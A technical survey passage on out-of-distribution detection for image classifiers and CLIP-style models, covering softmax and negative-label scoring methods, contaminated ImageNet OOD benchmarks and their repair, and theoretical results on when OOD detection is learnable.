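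Applying a softmax improves OOD detection with CLIP, although softmax confidence is often a weak score for ordinary classifiers. With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, the average FPR@95 over four OOD datasets was 69.1% using the highest raw similarity and 42.7% using MCM, which applies a softmax to the similarities. Ming and colleagues explain that the usual training loss for classifiers already pushes the correct class's logit far above the rest, whereas CLIP's similarities to unrelated class names are nearly uniform, so the softmax is needed to magnify the small differences.

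They also prove that the softmax cannot raise the false positive rate if τ exceeds a certain bound. The proof assumes that, for every OOD image, the similarity of the second-best name exceeds the average similarity of all names except the best by less than δ. From a test with 100 ImageNet classes, they estimate the bound at 0.65, which is below τ = 1. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the detection threshold λ, because its denominator is Kλ − 1 and they put λ at about 0.011. If λ were 0.0106, which rounds to the same figure, the bound would be 1.05, above τ = 1. The measured improvement is better evidence for the softmax than this check of the theorem.

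With a larger CLIP model, MCM's FPR@95 on ImageNet fell to 38.2%, and averaging the embeddings of five differently worded sentences per class reduced it to 35.2%. Fine-tuning did not always help. In a test where known birds and unknown objects shared the same backgrounds, a classifier fine-tuned on CLIP's features accepted 39.6% of the unknown images as known, while MCM accepted only 5.9%, probably because the classifier had learned to rely on the background.

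### Known objects in a crowded picture

CLIP's image embedding describes the whole picture, so a known object can get lost among unknown ones. Most ImageNet photographs labelled "stretcher", for instance, also show people. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score for individual regions. CLIP normally merges its patch vectors into one before comparing them with text. GL-MCM skips the merging and maps each of the 14 × 14 patch vectors into the text space. It computes a softmax over the names for every patch, takes the highest value from any patch, and adds it to the ordinary score:

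S(x) = S_MCM(x) + λ · S_local(x)

Here λ is a weight, set to 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for pictures with several objects. On ImageNet, the combined score reduced average FPR@95 from 42.7% to 35.2%, while the local score alone did worse, at 73.6%. On 5,000 MS-COCO images, each with objects of one known class and at least one unknown class, the combined score reduced the rate from 74.0% to 62.2%.

These images count as ID because they contain a listed object, but an operator who wants to reject any image with an unlisted object would need them to count as OOD. Miyai and colleagues leave this choice to the user, who can adjust λ. However, a higher λ only makes the detector more likely to accept mixed images and does not make it search them for unknown objects.

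### NegLabel: adding names for the unknown

MCM accepts the saddle because the list contains nothing that describes a saddle better than "horse". Fort and colleagues had already given CLIP the outliers' true names, but an operator rarely knows those. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of words that are unlikely to describe a known image. Their method, NegLabel, scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known names:

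S(x) = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s/τ))

They set τ to 0.01. In CLIP, an image and a matching text typically have a similarity of only about 0.3, against 0.1 for a mismatch, so a higher temperature would hide the difference. Suppose that the negative labels are "leather" and "woollen":

| Image | leather | woollen | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cat in a garden | 0.15 | 0.17 | 99.96% |
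| Sheepskin rug | 0.20 | 0.29 | 7.0% |
| Saddle | 0.29 | 0.15 | 4.7% |

The saddle's similarity to "horse" is still 0.26. Its similarity to "leather" is only 0.03 higher, but at this temperature that makes the "leather" term e³ ≈ 20 times as large, which reverses the verdict. Because the score sums over all the known names, a dog that matches "husky" and "malamute" equally no longer gets a lower score for it.

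Jiang and colleagues take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, compare each with all the known class names, and keep the 10,000 farthest away as the negative list. They define a word's distance as the 5th percentile of its distances to the known names, rather than the minimum, so that one odd class name cannot exclude a useful word. With ImageNet's 1,000 names, that is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name. A word can therefore be very close to one class and still enter the negative list.

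According to *NegRefine* (2025), CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarity than general ones, so a subcategory among the negatives can score higher than the known class it belongs to and cause a false rejection. If "tabby" were on the negative list and had a similarity of 0.30 to the cat photograph, the photograph's score would fall from 99.96% to 0.7%. WordNet's many names of people and places also cause false rejections. Jiang and colleagues limit the damage by splitting the negatives into 100 groups and averaging the scores from each group, so that one bad word affects only one group's score.

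The argument for using many negatives is statistical. Suppose an ID image matches each negative label with a probability of 5% and an OOD image with 10%. With 100 independent labels, the expected numbers of matches are 5 and 10, with standard deviations of about 2 and 3, so the two groups overlap. With 10,000, the expected numbers are 500 and 1,000, with standard deviations of about 22 and 30, and the overlap is negligible. However, English words are not independent, and the words chosen later are closer to the known class names. On ImageNet, FPR@95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 negatives to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000. Choosing 10,000 words at random instead of mining them gave 34.7%, so the way the words are chosen matters about as much as how many there are.

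### EOE: asking a language model for lookalikes

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong et al., 2024) gets its negative labels from GPT-3.5. The method, EOE, uses a different prompt for each kind of OOD image. For far-OOD images, GPT-3.5 sorts the known classes into broad categories and lists things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them. For near-OOD images, it lists three lookalikes for each class, and for fine-grained tasks it lists other species or models of the same kind. The score is the highest softmax probability of any known class name minus a quarter of the highest probability of any name GPT-3.5 proposed.

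The detector can correctly reject an unknown object even when it matches the object to the wrong proposed name. In one test, the language model suggested "submarine" as a lookalike for a known class. Photographs of steam locomotives, an unknown class, matched "submarine" better than any other name, so the detector rejected them. But detection got worse when Cao and colleagues asked the language model for unrelated or dissimilar things instead of lookalikes.

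They also tested the true names of the unknown classes as negative labels. With sets of ten and twenty ImageNet classes taking turns as known and unknown, the average FPR@95 was 11.2% for MCM, 9.1% for EOE and 0.2% with the true names, so nearly all the remaining error in this test came from the choice of negative labels. When they split datasets of birds, cars, dishes and pets into known and unknown halves, EOE accepted 60.5% of the unknown images. Using the true names lowered this to 40.0% overall, but the rate for birds was still 61.2%. Better negative labels can't fix this, because CLIP's embeddings do not separate many similar species.

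EOE also requires the operator to know which kind of OOD image to expect, since that determines the prompt. Cao and colleagues treat this as a minor limit because the far-OOD prompt alone still beat MCM in most of their tests. A more serious limit is that the known classes may be too specialised or too new for the language model to interpret correctly.

### Results on ImageNet before and after 2025

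All the figures below are FPR@95 with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset. The first four rows are results from 2022 to 2024 using CLIP with a ViT-B/16. The last two come from *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested NegLabel and its own method on a larger CLIP model at higher resolution.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
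|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.9% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% |
| GL-MCM | 17.4% | 30.8% | 37.6% | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| EOE | 12.3% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| NegLabel, larger CLIP | 1.1% | 21.8% | 31.8% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| Debiased negative mining, larger CLIP | 1.1% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 38.2% | 21.6% |

Negative labels have nearly solved iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, but textures remain hard. The 2026 method leads NegLabel by about two points. Its claim to be the state of the art is weak because the comparison includes no image–text method later than NegLabel, omitting refinements such as CSP, which improves the choice of adjectives. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports consistent gains over earlier zero-shot methods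 on this benchmark and OpenOOD.

Results are much worse on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. NegLabel's average FPR@95 there was 74.6% with WordNet negatives and 58.6% with negatives that a GPT model proposed as close siblings of every class. Using the true names would have reduced it to 13.8%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness on their two harder datasets, where SigLIP without negative labels accepted 77.2% of OOD images.

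### Asking a multimodal model directly

Recent detectors use multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, to suggest negative labels. An operator could also show such a model a picture and ask directly whether it belongs to any class on the list. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reuses EOE's near-OOD prompt almost word for word but adds the image, so that the model can suggest lookalikes for that particular picture. *ANTS* (2025) stores test images that look unknown, has a multimodal model interpret them, and updates the negative labels during use. It claims the best results on zero-shot benchmarks, but the extra model takes up GPU memory.

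In both cases, the multimodal model supplies names but does not decide whether an image is out-of-distribution. The results therefore don't show how well such a model would do if an operator asked it directly, and the survey by Miyai and colleagues describes work on OOD detection with these models as in its infancy. A plain yes or no would also be hard to compare with the other methods, because AUROC and FPR@95 need a graded score, which the tester would have to extract from the model's answer probabilities or stated confidence.

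### Can a web-scale model meet an unknown class?

Conventional definitions describe OOD images as those from outside the training distribution, or those to which a model cannot or should not generalise. The 2025 survey argues that neither definition works for CLIP, because CLIP's pre-training covered so much that whether a test image is OOD does not depend on the pre-training data or on what CLIP can recognise. The survey instead adopts Ming and colleagues' definition, in which an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user lists.

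This definition makes sense for an operator, because a food classifier should reject selfies even though the underlying model has seen millions of faces. It also makes the task testable, because reading a list of class names is much easier than checking 400 million image–text pairs for a particular kind of object.

But the definition replaces the older question without answering it. As in Fort and colleagues' experiments, the "unknown" classes probably appeared in the pre-training data, because they have ordinary names and many photographs online. The near-perfect result on the ImageNet subsets with true names supports this. It is much less clear what happens with an object that no pre-training caption described, and negative labels might not help if none resembled it.

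Whether the class appeared in pre-training may not be decisive either. CLIP's training data probably included many of the birds in Cao and colleagues' test, yet the model confused them even when the right names were on the list. It rejected the locomotives without the right name on the list. A direct test of the older question would need images of things that did not exist when the model's training data were collected.

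## Errors in the ImageNet detection benchmarks and their repair

Most of the ImageNet results for CLIP use four datasets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. These were collected to train and test models on species, scenes or surface patterns. To test OOD detection, researchers picked categories outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or took the whole dataset, as with Textures, and counted every image as unknown. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this convention allows any dataset that shares no labels with the training set, which makes the choice fairly arbitrary. A worse problem is that two datasets can have no labels in common and still show the same objects.

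### Known objects among the "unknown" images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) drew 400 random images from each of twelve test sets and checked them for objects from the ImageNet classes. They ignored images they could not decide on, which were at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Source of the images | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
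| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | An earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| Textures without four patterns | Photographs of patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
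| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from categories that are ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, which matches the ImageNet class "hay". Others show a known object by accident. Images of striped textures often show zebras, and some photographs of table knives also show a plate. Unknown images taken from ImageNet-21K have the same problem, because its categories overlap in ways that the WordNet hierarchy behind them does not record. For example, WordNet does not link "police dog" to any breed, but most pictures in that category show German shepherds.

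The rates depend on the strict rule that an image is ID if a known object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. Without this rule, many of the accidental cases would count as unknown.

### What contamination does to FPR@95

Suppose that a share c of the "unknown" images show known objects. If a detector accepts a share a of those and a share f of the truly unknown images, its measured rate is

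FPR = c · a + (1 − c) · f

On Places, c is 0.595. A detector that rejects every unknown image and accepts 95% of the known ones has a measured rate of 0.595 × 0.95 = 56.5%. A weaker detector might overlook most background objects and accept only 40% of the known images and 20% of the unknown ones. Its measured rate is 31.9%, so it appears far better than the first detector.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found this effect in individual photographs. One shows a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, and this counted as a false positive. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, so this counted as a correct rejection.

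The formula also affects how to read the results for CLIP. NegLabel's FPR@95 on Places was 35.6%, well below 56.5%. Even if every image it accepted showed a known object, it must have rejected about 40% of the images with known objects, and the test counted those rejections as successes. On Textures, a detector with no errors on unknown images would still have an FPR@95 of about 24%, so the dataset itself may be part of the reason textures seem so hard for CLIP.

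Removing the known objects greatly lowers the error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports results before and after removal for EVA02-L, a Vision Transformer with 305 million parameters, using the best of 21 post-hoc scores each time. FPR@95 fell from 40.2% to 15.1% on Species, from 30.0% to 7.3% on SSB-easy and from 25.3% to 9.2% on Places. The average over eleven datasets fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so the figures for individual datasets are rough, but FPR@95 fell on all eleven.

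Contamination also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned the Species sample, a ViT's error fell by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6 points with softmax confidence.

### NINCO and OpenOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would need to solve the same problem that the set is meant to test. Their own dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions shown as a reminder of what to look for, and discarded any image that contained, or might contain, an object from an ImageNet class. They also read class names broadly. For example, they left out Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class "orangutan" could include them, although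 its scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.

On NINCO, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR@95 of 51.9% with softmax and 27.5% with the Mahalanobis score, averaged over the 64 classes. Some classes were far worse than average. With the Mahalanobis score, the ViT accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, mostly as bagels. Fur seals look like sea lions, but a ViT trained with all the ImageNet-21k labels classified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the images contain enough information to tell the two apart.

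One suspicion about the CIFAR experiments is that pre-training on ImageNet-21k helps because that dataset already contains the "unknown" classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k with classes that do not, and found that the advantage of pre-trained models was not substantially larger on the overlapping classes. This is decent evidence that pre-training improves the embeddings more generally, at least when ImageNet is the ID dataset.

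"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" adds 17 test sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black frames, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models, even though these scores do well on natural photographs.

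Zhang and colleagues included NINCO in the near-OOD group of OpenOOD v1.5, along with SSB-hard, a contaminated dataset of 49,000 images. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. No detector performed best on every dataset. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR@95 values are not comparable with those given here for NINCO.

### New classes without a new photographic style

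NINCO's images mostly come from outside ImageNet, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in how people took or selected the photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove these differences in *ImageNet-OOD*. They started from ImageNet-21K, which shares ImageNet's collection process, and dropped every class above or below a known class in WordNet. They also dropped all living things, whose categories overlap too irregularly, and pairs that people confuse by eye, such as violins and violas. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and six hours of reviewing images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

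The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of known classes, and the OOD images are photographs of unknown classes from ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Known-class sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
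| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B, which prunes the embedding | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat softmax by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD its lead disappeared, and none of the eight newer scores beat softmax by as much as one point. Every value in the last column is worse than chance, so the detectors usually rated a sketch of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax had the smallest bias of this kind.

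Another experiment used ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so any score computed from it should perform at chance. The scores did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they classified blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID. They must therefore depend partly on low-level image properties unrelated to what the network has learned.

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) build ImageNet-X without a second source by splitting ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones. They divide the classes under each WordNet parent between the two halves, so that Dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees are unknown. ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted images to both halves, so an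 unusual appearance doesn't indicate that the class is new. However, the split uses only labels, so a photograph in the unknown half can still contain an object from the known half.

They tested nine methods based on CLIP. The table gives AUROC for five of them, including CLIPN, which trains CLIP to recognise when a description does not fit an image, and NegPrompt, which learns negative text prompts from 16 labelled images per known class.

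| Method | Usual far-OOD sets | Usual near-OOD sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

NegLabel ranked first of the nine methods on the usual far-OOD sets but eighth on ImageNet-X. Its distant negative words help little when the unknown class is another breed of dog. The changes in appearance lowered every method's score by 3.7 to 7.3 points but barely changed the ranking. The "usual near-OOD" column is less reliable because it pools NINCO with SSB-hard, which is much larger and contaminated.

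Noda and colleagues made a similar split of satellite photographs by type of building or land use. All nine methods scored between 51% and 57% on it, barely above chance. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the known classes was only about 20%, so it hardly recognised the classes it had to distinguish from unknown ones.

### Unknown images inside ImageNet itself

ImageNet's validation set already contains some unknown images because its original annotators made mistakes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) starts from a re-annotation of all 50,000 validation images. The new annotators assigned no ImageNet class to 2,597 of them, marking 474 as showing none and 2,123 as uncertain.

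For each image, the new annotators saw the original label and a description by the language model GPT-5.4. They also had the results of a reverse image search, the classes that an image–text model ranked closest, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. They worked in three stages:

1. Two annotators independently judged whether the image was unknown, known or ambiguous. For an unknown image, they had to name what it showed.
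2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached a consensus.

They certified 655 images as unknown, with 522 different names. Another 962 did show an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that earlier annotators had explicitly judged to contain no ImageNet class, 197 did contain one, which shows how hard it is to confirm that all 1,000 classes are absent. The unknown images include a Denison barb (a small fish) originally labeled "electric ray" and a cloudy sky originally labeled "wool".

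The researchers tested 21 post-hoc scores on each of eight supervised models, using the remaining 48,365 validation images as in-distribution data. The table gives FPR@95 for the best score on each dataset.

| Model | iNaturalist plants | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 1.3% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.7% | 26.3% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
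| ViT-B/16 | 1.5% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 0.9% | 29.3% | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.8% | 17.0% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 1.2% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1.4% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

EVA02-L rejects nearly all iNaturalist plant images but accepts about two thirds of the unknown images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as EVA02-L, but does not do meaningfully better. Another 22 supervised models also accept at least 64.4% of the unknown images.

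Yang and colleagues' finding on ImageNet-OOD that newer scores hardly beat softmax probably holds for ordinary convolutional networks but not for large pre-trained models. The known and unknown images here also come from one collection, yet on EVA02-L, replacing softmax with relative Mahalanobis with normalized embeddings raised AUROC from 74.4% to 84.2%. On ResNet-50, the same change raised it only from 71.8% to 74.2%.

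### What the true labels add

The eight image–text models did worse than the supervised ones when given only the names of the known classes. Negative labels improved their results. The table gives FPR@95 for three of the image–text models, ordered by model size.

| Source of the negative labels | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best score from known names | 87.0% | 84.0% | 71.8% |
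| WordNet | 80.2% | 75.3% | 68.9% |
| EOE's language-model prompt | 79.7% | 74.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4, 20 lookalikes per known class | 73.4% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| The 522 true names | 33.6% | 21.5% | 6.0% |

SigLIP2-g accepts about 39 of the 655 unknown images when the list contains their true names, and about 336 when it contains GPT-5.4's lookalikes instead. The model and scoring rule are the same in both cases, so the embeddings already distinguish, for example, a tayra from a weasel once "tayra" is on the list. For SigLIP2-g, most of the remaining error comes from not knowing which words to add. Even with the true names, the smaller CLIP model accepts a third of the unknown images, so its embeddings also contribute to the error.

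*Fi-ImageNet-1k* attributes the gap to vocabulary coverage, which is probably only part of the explanation. The true list is also very short, while GPT-5.4's has about 19,600 names. Some of those names will match known images well and lower their scores, so the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of known images, and the detector then accepts more unknown images too. When the researchers used all the lookalikes from ten runs, about 74 per known class, the average error over the eight models rose slightly, from about 59% to 60.9%. A longer list of guesses is therefore unlikely to close the gap by itself.

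An operator could not reproduce the 6.0%, because someone had to identify every unknown image first. Even as a limit, it may be a little optimistic, since the annotators discarded images they could not name.

### Is the test too hard or too small?

The original annotators mistook every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k for an example of a known class. A detector's error rate on this dataset therefore applies to unknown images that people also mistake for known ones, not to unknown images in general. A wildlife monitor or a medical system may receive many such images, while a food classifier that is sent selfies may receive hardly any.

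The difficulty extends beyond closely related species and models. The annotators marked 358 of the images as close siblings of their original class and 297 as ordinary. MCM accepted an average of 83.1% of the siblings and 75.6% of the ordinary images across the eight image–text models.

Mistakes in the training labels could also explain some of the errors. ImageNet's training images were collected the same way, so a supervised classifier may have learned from other barbs labeled "electric ray". But the image–text models had no ImageNet-specific training and did no better without negative labels, so mistakes in the training labels are unlikely to be the main cause.

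The small size of the dataset matters less than it might seem. If p is the true acceptance rate and n the number of images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 1/(2√655) ≈ 1.95 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is below 3.9 points, while EVA02-L's error is 16.8 points higher on this dataset than on the hardest of the older ones. The researchers also drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other datasets, and the average result stayed within 0.13 points of the result on the full set. However, the dataset is too small to rank the best detectors, because EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B differ by only four images.

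### From FPR@95 to alarms

Suppose a system receives 100,000 images, 1% of them unknown, and its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. It then rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 known images, whatever its FPR@95. With the 16.9% FPR@95 from NINCO, it also rejects 831 of the 1,000 unknown images, so about one in seven of its 5,781 rejections is correct. With the 65% from Fi-ImageNet-1k, it rejects only 350 unknown images, and about one in fifteen of its 5,300 rejections is correct.

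In the second case, 650 of the 94,700 images that the system accepts are still unknown. The detector has reduced the share of unknown images from 1% to 0.69%, and in exchange an operator has to review or discard 4,950 good images.

At the same threshold, even a detector that caught all 1,000 unknown images would still raise 5,950 alarms, of which about one in six would be correct. To reduce false alarms, an operator has to accept more than 95% of known images, and FPR@95 does not measure how many unknown images the detector would then miss.

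### Choices that make detectors look better

Many published numbers use the best detector for each test set. For EVA02-L, seven different scores each ranked first on at least one of the eleven older datasets. An operator has to choose one score before seeing the unknown images, and a bad choice can increase the error. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, DINOv3-7B's error was 64.4% with relative Mahalanobis on normalized embeddings and 93.0% with the plain Mahalanobis score.

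Zhang and colleagues found that several earlier studies, including that of Liang and colleagues, tuned detectors on the unknown images used to test them. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore sets aside 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning, and the unknown classes in the tuning set do not appear in the test. This is a clear improvement, although the OpenImage-O tuning images share a source with one of the far-OOD test sets.

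*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also has this problem. It cut NegLabel's WordNet list from 10,000 words to 5,000 because that worked better on this benchmark, and it used the best of EOE's three prompts. The choice of prompt changed the average error from 83.4% to 70.2%. The prompt that performed best here was 12.5 points worse than another on Places. Such tuning makes the detectors look better than they would in use, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the benchmark is hard.

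Similar AUROCs can also hide very different rates of missed images. EVA02-L's best AUROC was slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k (84.2%) than on ImageNet-1K-OOD (83.3%), but its best FPR@95 was much worse (65.0% against 48.2%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable because they reject too many known images. Noda and colleagues report only AUROC, so an operator cannot tell from NegPrompt's 81.0% on ImageNet-X how many unknown dogs the method would miss.

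## What can be proved about detecting unknown inputs

Benchmark results apply only to the kinds of unknown image in the benchmark, but a guarantee would also have to cover unknown images that nobody has collected. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when such a guarantee is possible for a detector trained only on known images. They extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

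### The learning problem

A learning algorithm receives n labelled images drawn independently from the ID distribution, and no OOD images. From a fixed class of rules, such as those that one network architecture can represent, it picks a rule h that assigns every image either to a known class or to "unknown". If a share α of the test images is OOD, the rule's error rate is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

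where R_in is the share of ID images that the rule rejects or misclassifies, and R_out is the share of OOD images that it accepts.

Nobody knows in advance which OOD images will turn up, so the theory covers a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for a family if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error of any rule in its class as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. Some ordinary classification algorithms achieve this for all distributions at once, but Fang and colleagues prove that no OOD detection algorithm can, unless its rules are trivial.

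### Why overlap makes detection unlearnable

Suppose each image is a single number, with ID images spread evenly between 0 and 1 and OOD images between 0.5 and 1.5. A rule can avoid all errors on ID images by accepting everything, or all errors on OOD images by rejecting everything, but no rule can avoid both kinds of error. If a rule accepts a length L of the overlap between 0.5 and 1, it rejects at least a fraction 0.5 − L of the ID images and accepts at least a fraction L of the OOD images, so the two error rates, R_in and R_out, add up to at least 0.5.

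When OOD images are rare, the best rule accepts the overlap. When they are common, the best rule rejects it. The training images are the same in both cases and contain no information about α, so the algorithm cannot adapt its rule and must do badly in at least one case. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition for learning with an unknown α:

min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

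In the example with α = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.

AUROC does not depend on α, but overlap between the ID and OOD distributions still limits detection. For example, with the same ID images, the OOD distribution could be spread evenly over either the lower or the upper half of the ID range. The best ranking for either case has an AUROC of 75%. But an equal mix of the two OOD distributions is exactly the ID distribution, so any single ranking averages 50% over them. An algorithm that has only ID images cannot determine which of the two it will face.

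### Why separating the distributions is not enough

Suppose instead that the possible images are N points between 0 and 1, where one point is OOD and the ID images are spread evenly over the rest. The distributions don't overlap, so a rule that accepts every point except the OOD one is perfect. But if N is a million and the algorithm has 1,000 training images, at least 999,000 points are unseen, and any of them could be the OOD image. Accepting all the unseen points means accepting the OOD image, while rejecting them all means rejecting about 99.9% of ID images. More training images would help for this N, but N can always be larger, so no sample size is enough for the whole family.

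This happens even with very simple rules. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Fang and colleagues conjectured that it is also enough for OOD detection whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove this using the class "accept everything except one point", which has a VC dimension of 1 because its rules can reject any one point but never two. They also show that every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of separate distributions. If 10% of images are OOD (α = 0.1), that error is at least 9%, which is at best slightly below the 10% error of accepting everything.

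For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that separate distributions are learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, because a 224×224 colour image with 256 levels per value can take 256^150,528 forms. But this number corresponds to N in the example above, so the result gives no guarantee at any realistic sample size.

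### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Detection becomes possible if there is a gap between the distributions. Suppose every OOD image is farther than a known distance τ from every ID image. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector accepts a new image only if it lies within τ of some training image, which makes it the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts an OOD image, and it rejects fewer ID images as the training set grows.

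Garov and Chaudhuri also weaken the definition of learnability by letting the necessary sample size depend on the distributions. The table gives their results for both definitions.

| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the distributions | One sample size for the whole family |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Gap larger than a known τ | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
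| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes at a limited rate | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The third row is the most relevant to near-OOD detection because it doesn't require a fixed gap between the ID and OOD regions. If the ID density can change only gradually, it must fall to zero before the OOD region begins, so few ID images lie close to the border.

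These positive results are still far from a usable guarantee for a Vision Transformer. Suppose embeddings have 768 values and ID images fill a ball with a diameter of 4τ. Each training image covers a ball of half that diameter, which has 1/2^768 of the volume, so the detector needs at least 2^768 training images, or about 10^231. Real embeddings occupy a much smaller part of the space, which is why nearest neighbours can work in practice. But an operator can't measure a gap that holds for every unknown object without having those objects.

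The impossibility theorems cover every algorithm, including one that starts from a pre-trained network. But they concern the worst pair in a family, so a detector could still do well on most of the objects a camera records. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors and that nobody should expect a universal one.

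### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues criticize detectors built on classifiers for measuring whether an image's features are atypical or its label is uncertain, rather than whether the image comes from a different distribution.

In their clearest example, they trained a small ResNet on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they then used dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two classes overlapped almost completely.

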